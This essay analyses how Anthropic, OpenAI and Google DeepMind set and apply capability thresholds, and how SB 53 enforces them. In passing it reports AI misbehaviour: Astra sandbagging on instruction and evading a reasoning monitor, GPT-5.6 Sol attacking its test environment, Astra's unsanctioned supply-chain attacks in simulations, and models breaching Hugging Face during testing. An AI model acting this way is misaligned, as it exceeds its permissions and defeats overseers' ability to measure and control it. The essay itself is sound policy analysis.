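The system card gave two rough pass marks. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower mark, so a company that treated the mark as sufficient would have released it under ASL-2. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic instead released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, while Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out.

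The caution was reasonable, because 2.53 was not a precise result. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 2.86, above the lower mark. No model could have reached the upper mark of 5 in this trial, because with the internet-only group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4.

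This decision is the best evidence that the policy forced early action. Anthropic accepted stronger safeguards without proof that they were necessary, and before anyone had used the model to cause a catastrophe. The pass mark alone would not have produced that result. Anthropic acted because a 2024 rule on the burden of proof required it to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise. Without that rule, a company with the same trial result could have cited its score of 2.8 and left its safeguards unchanged.

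In a post explaining the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. This is the company's own account, but a requirement that safeguards be ready before release would plausibly have that effect. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could apply ASL-3 at reasonable cost. The policy would face a harder test if a model were finished but its safeguards were expensive or months from completion.

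By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory, which is closer to the real threat than a written plan, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

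### Scores for automated research

Anthropic attached more numbers to its threshold for automated research, and its models exceeded several of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the first level, AI R&D-4, at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. If a model reached it, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and a written case that the risk of the model pursuing its own harmful goals had been reduced to an acceptable level. A second level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

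At first, Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This was the old autonomy test in a new role. Once models could do such tasks, the company had to test for the full threshold, and it used harder tasks with pass marks based partly on how long the work would take a skilled person. The system cards for two successive models show what happened:

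| Evidence | Pass mark | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the code that trains a small language model | 4 times faster | About 16.5 times | 30 times or more |
| Anthropic's internal set of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.61 |
| Repairing difficult software faults | More than half of 45 | 21 | 21 |
| Staff who thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher | None set | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |

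In another test, Opus 4.6 had to speed up low-level code for AI chips. The pass mark was a 300-fold improvement, which Anthropic considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold improvement with a special set of supporting tools, but less than half that in the standard set-up. Whether it reached the pass mark therefore depended on how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities.

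Anthropic concluded that neither model had crossed AI R&D-4. For Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that the automated tests no longer helped rule out the threshold, and it relied mainly on the staff survey. There is a good argument for this. A pass mark is a bad proxy for a job if a model can exceed it while plainly unable to do the job. An entry-level researcher does much more than speed up code, and people who use a model every day know where it fails.

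The survey was still weak evidence. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17 percent of similar staff holding the opposite view. The respondents also worked for the company whose duties depended on the answer. The first survey was about what the model could already do, while the second was about what it could do within three months, given better tools. In both, the median respondent thought the model had roughly doubled their own productivity.

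Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing another kind of evidence, a sabotage risk report, which argues in detail that a model is unlikely to undermine the company's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had written the first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the policy might later impose, and judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be very low but not negligible.

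Anthropic would have had to write a case about harmful goals for a model that crossed AI R&D-4. It produced something similar for a model it judged to be below the threshold, so this judgement was not simply a way of avoiding the requirement. But Anthropic applied the burden of proof differently than it had for biological weapons in May 2025, when it treated a threshold as crossed because it was uncertain. In February 2026, it acknowledged growing uncertainty and still decided that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold.

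### From one junior researcher to twice the rate of progress

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy again. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold based on what an entry-level researcher can do. Its threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably connected with automation. A separate section on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings now covers some of the danger that AI R&D-4 was meant to address, whether or not models can do a researcher's whole job.

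Since 2024, Anthropic has defined dramatic acceleration as a doubling, but it has changed what has to double. In 2024, the term meant two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress was 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold. In April 2026, it clarified that it meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July, it added that progress must be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly.

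The July change matters if other sources of progress are declining. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI, and AI tools restore it to that speed. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but the new threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that in such a case people could reasonably expect the trend to continue at the same speed, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but the change took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the company assessed its models for its next risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, openly lists the new threshold among the changes since the previous report.

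The new mark soon proved as hard to apply as the old ones. METR spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the investigation found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

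The central estimate is therefore exactly on the pass mark, and the range extends well to either side. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth. Growth would be about 17-fold at 1.3 times the normal rate and 729-fold at 3 times. METR's comparison period may also be too recent, because AI tools were already helping researchers in 2025. If so, the acceleration compared with a time before such help would be greater than METR's estimate.

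People who looked at this evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously describes it as plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

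Crossing the threshold would have milder consequences for Anthropic than reaching a pass mark would have had in 2023, when the company had promised to pause training if the safeguards were not ready. Under the current policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a model above the threshold and leaves out important information. It has promised to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic therefore has less incentive to keep a model below the threshold, or to interpret the evidence as showing that it is below, and the threshold has less effect on what the company does.

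### Outside reviews in place of a score

Anybody who knows the score can tell whether it reaches a pass mark of 50 percent, but an argument is harder to check, so the new policy depends much more on outside reviewers. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and has tended to accept their conclusions about risk more readily than the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its next report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

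Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that rating for METR in October. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and they did not put much weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its attempts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

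That criticism is serious for a policy based on arguments. If the main reason for calling the risk low is that models lack certain abilities, the conclusion may stop being true as soon as they gain them, and a method that cannot detect the change will keep producing the same result. A fixed pass mark has a similar weakness when the test measures the wrong thing, but people can at least see when a model reaches the mark.

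The review was also fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. METR had much more access for its investigation of research speed, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

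### Discipline or a moving target?

The first argument for the policy's numbers is that they were meant to prompt action. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes the first goal as creating "forcing functions". If a company has said publicly that it is unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections, its staff have a reason to build those protections in time. The ASL-3 decision is a good example. Another is the routine testing every few months, which the company might easily have postponed if it had never named an interval.

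The case against the pass marks is that they constrained Anthropic only weakly, because the company rarely let a number decide whether a model was safe enough. Opus 4 scored below a pass mark but received stronger safeguards. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored above several pass marks, but Anthropic did not count them as having crossed the threshold, which allowed it to continue under its existing safety level. Anthropic based both decisions on a broader judgement that it could defend, but only the first led to more protection.

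Anthropic kept looking for evidence after a model had scored on the favourable side of a mark, which doesn't fit the idea that people treat compliance as sufficient. It also abandoned most of its early figures instead of adjusting them slightly, so there is little sign of anchoring. The company loosened some rules just before they applied. It may have done so to avoid burdensome duties, or because people examine a rule most closely when they are about to use it and usually find faults in it then. Outsiders could distinguish these explanations by checking whether last-minute revisions tighten the rules about as often as they loosen them.

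A stronger test would be whether Anthropic has held back a model because of a score. The company's assessment of the policy's first two and a half years mentions improved safeguards but no training run paused for this reason. The policy may have worked, with safeguards ready on time, or Anthropic may never have let the pass marks force a pause.

Anthropic gives three main reasons for moving away from fixed marks. Its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which they were clearly close to a threshold but nobody could establish whether they had passed it. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it did not, because the political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this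 would have defeated their purpose.

The first of these is about measurement, but the other two are about what Anthropic can realistically do while its competitors continue, and they mark a larger change than removing any numerical threshold. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that dangerous models at other companies did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. A year later, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also lets Anthropic cite competitors' models to justify going ahead with a risky one, if its board and an independent trust approve.

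GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that on balance it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow. That seems right for Anthropic, since a promise to pause that nobody expects it to keep protects no one and misleads the public. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its risk reports.

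## Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe dangerous abilities in words and then choose test scores that suggest a model may have them. OpenAI first gave its highest rating on 1 September 2026, to a model called Astra, which it released two days later.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

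| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
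| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

All models rated High need strong security against theft. OpenAI must also protect against misuse of models rated High in biology or cybersecurity before releasing them. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect against the model's own misaligned behaviour before using it on a large scale internally. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

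### What changed after 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its own thresholds speculative. The company rewrote much of it in April 2025:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk is medium or lower with safeguards in place | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
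| Critical flaw-finding ability | Covers "all software projects" | Covers many well-protected critical systems |
| Growth in effective compute that triggers testing | More than twofold | No figure |
| Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | No provision | Allowed on three conditions |

Under the first version, OpenAI would retest a model with its safeguards on to see whether its risk rating had fallen. It later called this approach flawed. The criticism is fair, because a safeguard such as banning suspicious users can reduce harm without lowering the model's score. But the new rule, that a risk must be "sufficiently" small, is harder to verify than a fall in rating from high to medium because it relies much more on judgement. People can disagree indefinitely about whether a company has met it.

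The change to the Critical level made the policy stricter in one respect. The old wording would have been nearly impossible to meet because nobody could test a model against all software. Astra might still have been Critical under the 2023 version, which had the same alternative condition about new kinds of attack. OpenAI would then have needed safeguards that lowered Astra's risk by two levels before releasing it.

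The clause about rivals applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its requirements if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 40 percent, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 41 percent. The condition about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The rival's safeguards could therefore become the reference point for what is enough. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra.

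### Turning the words into scores

OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports adjusted scores for the High level in biology. These scores count refusals as correct answers, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still be able to answer them.

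| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two of the four thresholds before the adjustment and three after it. The adjustment added 16 correct answers on the 60-question test of hands-on knowledge. OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High.

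Most of these thresholds come from the scores of human experts. In the virology test, the 78th percentile score among 36 experts was 30.8 percent, which OpenAI rounded to 31 percent as an estimate for the 80th percentile. That is a reasonable way to choose a number, but the framework's High level concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. A model that knows more than most virologists may or may not be able to teach a novice to handle a virus.

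The scores for Critical biology have a weaker basis. OpenAI set a threshold of 0.60 for predicting how mutations affect a protein, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing such a figure is difficult. Astra scored 0.40 and stayed on the safe side of the thresholds in three other tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. Three of the four tests were new, so outsiders could not examine their thresholds before seeing Astra's results.

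Low scores are also reassuring only if the model did not underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. These tests show that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, but they are not evidence that it did so in the biology tests.

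### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not implemented the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Since January, California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so failing to implement those safeguards could violate the law.

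OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in the model, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the framework's text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

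The disputed phrase, "in conjunction with", appears in the framework's explanation of the risk from models rated High for cybersecurity. According to that explanation, a model that can get past OpenAI's controls and also has long-range autonomy could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The adjacent list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High for cybersecurity, whether or not it has long-range autonomy. A later table on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a High rating in any tracked area.

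The Midas Project has the better reading, because nothing in the text suggests that OpenAI's view of the model's abilities removed the need for a safeguards report. That view could still have been relevant, since an appendix accepts a lack of autonomy as one possible argument that the risk is low, but the company should have made that argument in the report. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether his office was investigating.

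The High rating changed some of OpenAI's safeguards. The company says it has strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with every launch since February. The disputed safeguards were for internal use, and in July OpenAI models breached Hugging Face during internal testing. Nobody has shown that those safeguards would have prevented the breach, but OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not previously covered every internal run in which models used tools.

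### Astra from pause to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The release followed 27 days later:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July to early August | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach |
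| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many smaller jobs were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to approved users |

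The effects of the breach and the Astra results are hard to separate because they came so close together. The two-week pause was a response to the breach, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the breach and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. The clearest effect of the possible Critical rating is a rule that OpenAI added on 7 August, requiring it to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, including outside training and testing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers, so the possible rating had a practical effect beyond the label.

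But OpenAI did less than the framework's strongest language suggests. The framework calls for a halt to development, whereas Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI could argue that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, or that its new security rules were the Critical safeguards the framework called for. If the first argument is right, the duty to halt began on the same day the company declared its safeguards good enough. The second argument is stronger, but OpenAI had published detailed standards only for High models, and it appears to have used a series of blog posts in place of a Critical standard. In 2025, it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the framework,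 but when it announced Astra's rating two weeks later, it still linked to the 2025 version.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post gives no minimum acceptable score. A score above 90 percent doesn't by itself show that the safeguards were sufficient. If an attacker had ten independent tricks and each worked 8.5 percent of the time, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time. This figure overstates the danger, because attackers would also face other defences, such as programs that scan their messages.

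Tests of Astra's own behaviour gave conflicting results. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show a model is reliable everywhere. Later that month, the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that the company had become less able to monitor the model's reasoning.

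### How the British results bear on the rating

OpenAI based the Critical rating mainly on what its experts saw Astra do. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests models on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another it had learned in training. The more convincing evidence was that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

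The framework's word "many" left room for doubt. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. A cautious critic could have said in September that Astra had broken into a few systems and that OpenAI was exaggerating the model's power.

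In December, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) made that view harder to defend. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with good security and no deliberately planted way in. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below 76 percent, it would succeed 11 times in a row less than 5 percent of the time.

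This is strong evidence for the other way to qualify as Critical, which is to plan and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In its blog post on the test, the institute said the results supported the Critical rating for both models. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results support OpenAI's judgement about what Astra can do, but not OpenAI's judgement that the released version was safe enough.

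### Google DeepMind's alert levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. It also sets a lower alert threshold on its tests. A model at that threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of testing, so the company should begin to prepare. This safety margin resembles the one Anthropic tried to build into its first policy.

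The distance between the two levels should depend on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. Suppose a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the critical level, scores rise by 10 points a month, and the company tests every three months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 50. If scores start rising twice as fast, the threshold should fall to 20. If the company keeps it at 50, a model could score below the threshold on one test and pass the critical level before the next.

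Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity in 2025. The critical level was the ability to cut the cost of serious cyberattacks to a tenth or less. Google's report on the Gemini 2.5 models said that the model had not reached that level, but that later versions might within months. Google said it was speeding up its work on safeguards and preparing a response plan. It kept the model on sale, as its framework allowed, though a response under the framework can also include pausing release or development.

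That November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was also past the alert threshold and below the critical level. The repeated warning could mean that progress was slower than Google had feared, or that its safeguards team had used the extra time well. Staff may also stop treating the alert as urgent after several models pass the threshold without serious consequences. Outsiders could check whether this has happened by comparing what Google spent on cyber safeguards before and after each alert, but the company does not publish those figures.

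OpenAI has no separate alert level, but its framework applies to models it expects to become Critical, and its statement that it "cannot rule out" that level served much the same purpose for Astra. Google's approach has the advantage of setting the warning score in advance. OpenAI's warning came when its experts became worried, which could be earlier or later than a score would have triggered it.

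### Have the companies' levels converged?

The policies have become similar in form. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. Some of this is deliberate borrowing. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing risks.

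The levels for biological weapons are also similar. OpenAI's High level and the capability threshold Anthropic set in 2024 both concern significant help for people with basic technical training. The baselines differ slightly. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used the online resources of 2023. Both companies were responding to the same fear, so they could have arrived at similar wording without reading each other's policies.

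The numbers have converged much less. Anthropic's first policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Three months later OpenAI chose a twofold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind chose a sixfold one. If Anthropic's figure had been a focal point, the others would have copied it. It could have been a weak anchor, but the other two figures are on opposite sides of it, and nobody knows what the companies would have chosen without it.

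Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about how much AI research must speed up before it counts as a major danger. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement is a fivefold acceleration, in which an advance that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take four. METR's estimate for Anthropic, between 1.3 and 3 times, is centred on Anthropic's threshold but lies entirely below OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines, but the same laboratory could reasonably be judged dangerous under one policy and well short of dangerous under the other.

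### When the law enforces a company's own levels

Each company subject to SB 53 chooses its own levels and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than a voluntary plan "of your choice" and honesty about it. The law therefore makes a company's levels enforceable only against that company.

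That could make companies write vaguer promises. A developer that promises to halt work at a certain score can break the law by continuing, but one that promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk is much harder to catch. OpenAI chose that phrase before SB 53 passed, so the law did not cause the vague wording. An early critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version gave so little detail about how certain OpenAI had to be that it "isn't much of a commitment". But the ambiguity helped OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed.

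In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document explaining how it complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. If regulators accept the newer document as the one OpenAI must follow, some promises in the older one may become voluntary again. Courts would have to settle that, and the ban on misleading statements about compliance might still apply.

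OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives some evidence that laws influence which risks companies consider. OpenAI removed persuasion from an earlier framework in April 2025, but the new one brings back a version of it as "harmful manipulation", alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The European code of July 2025 names the same four risks, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework two months later.

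According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new framework defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. These figures match SB 53's, except that the law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm. OpenAI evidently adopted the lower figures to comply with the law and kept the higher ones for its own policy, so there is little sign that the law changed the company's view of what counts as severe.

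Companies can also influence the law. In August, OpenAI requested compulsory monitoring during development, three days after describing its own new monitoring system. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thinks such a rule could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot easily afford to comply, but that the protections may be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If California sets a common baseline, as the governor's advisers recommended in November, officials will probably look first at what the leading companies already do. They would then need separate evidence that those practices are enough, because OpenAI designed its monitoring in a few weeks, after a breach and while preparing to release a model.
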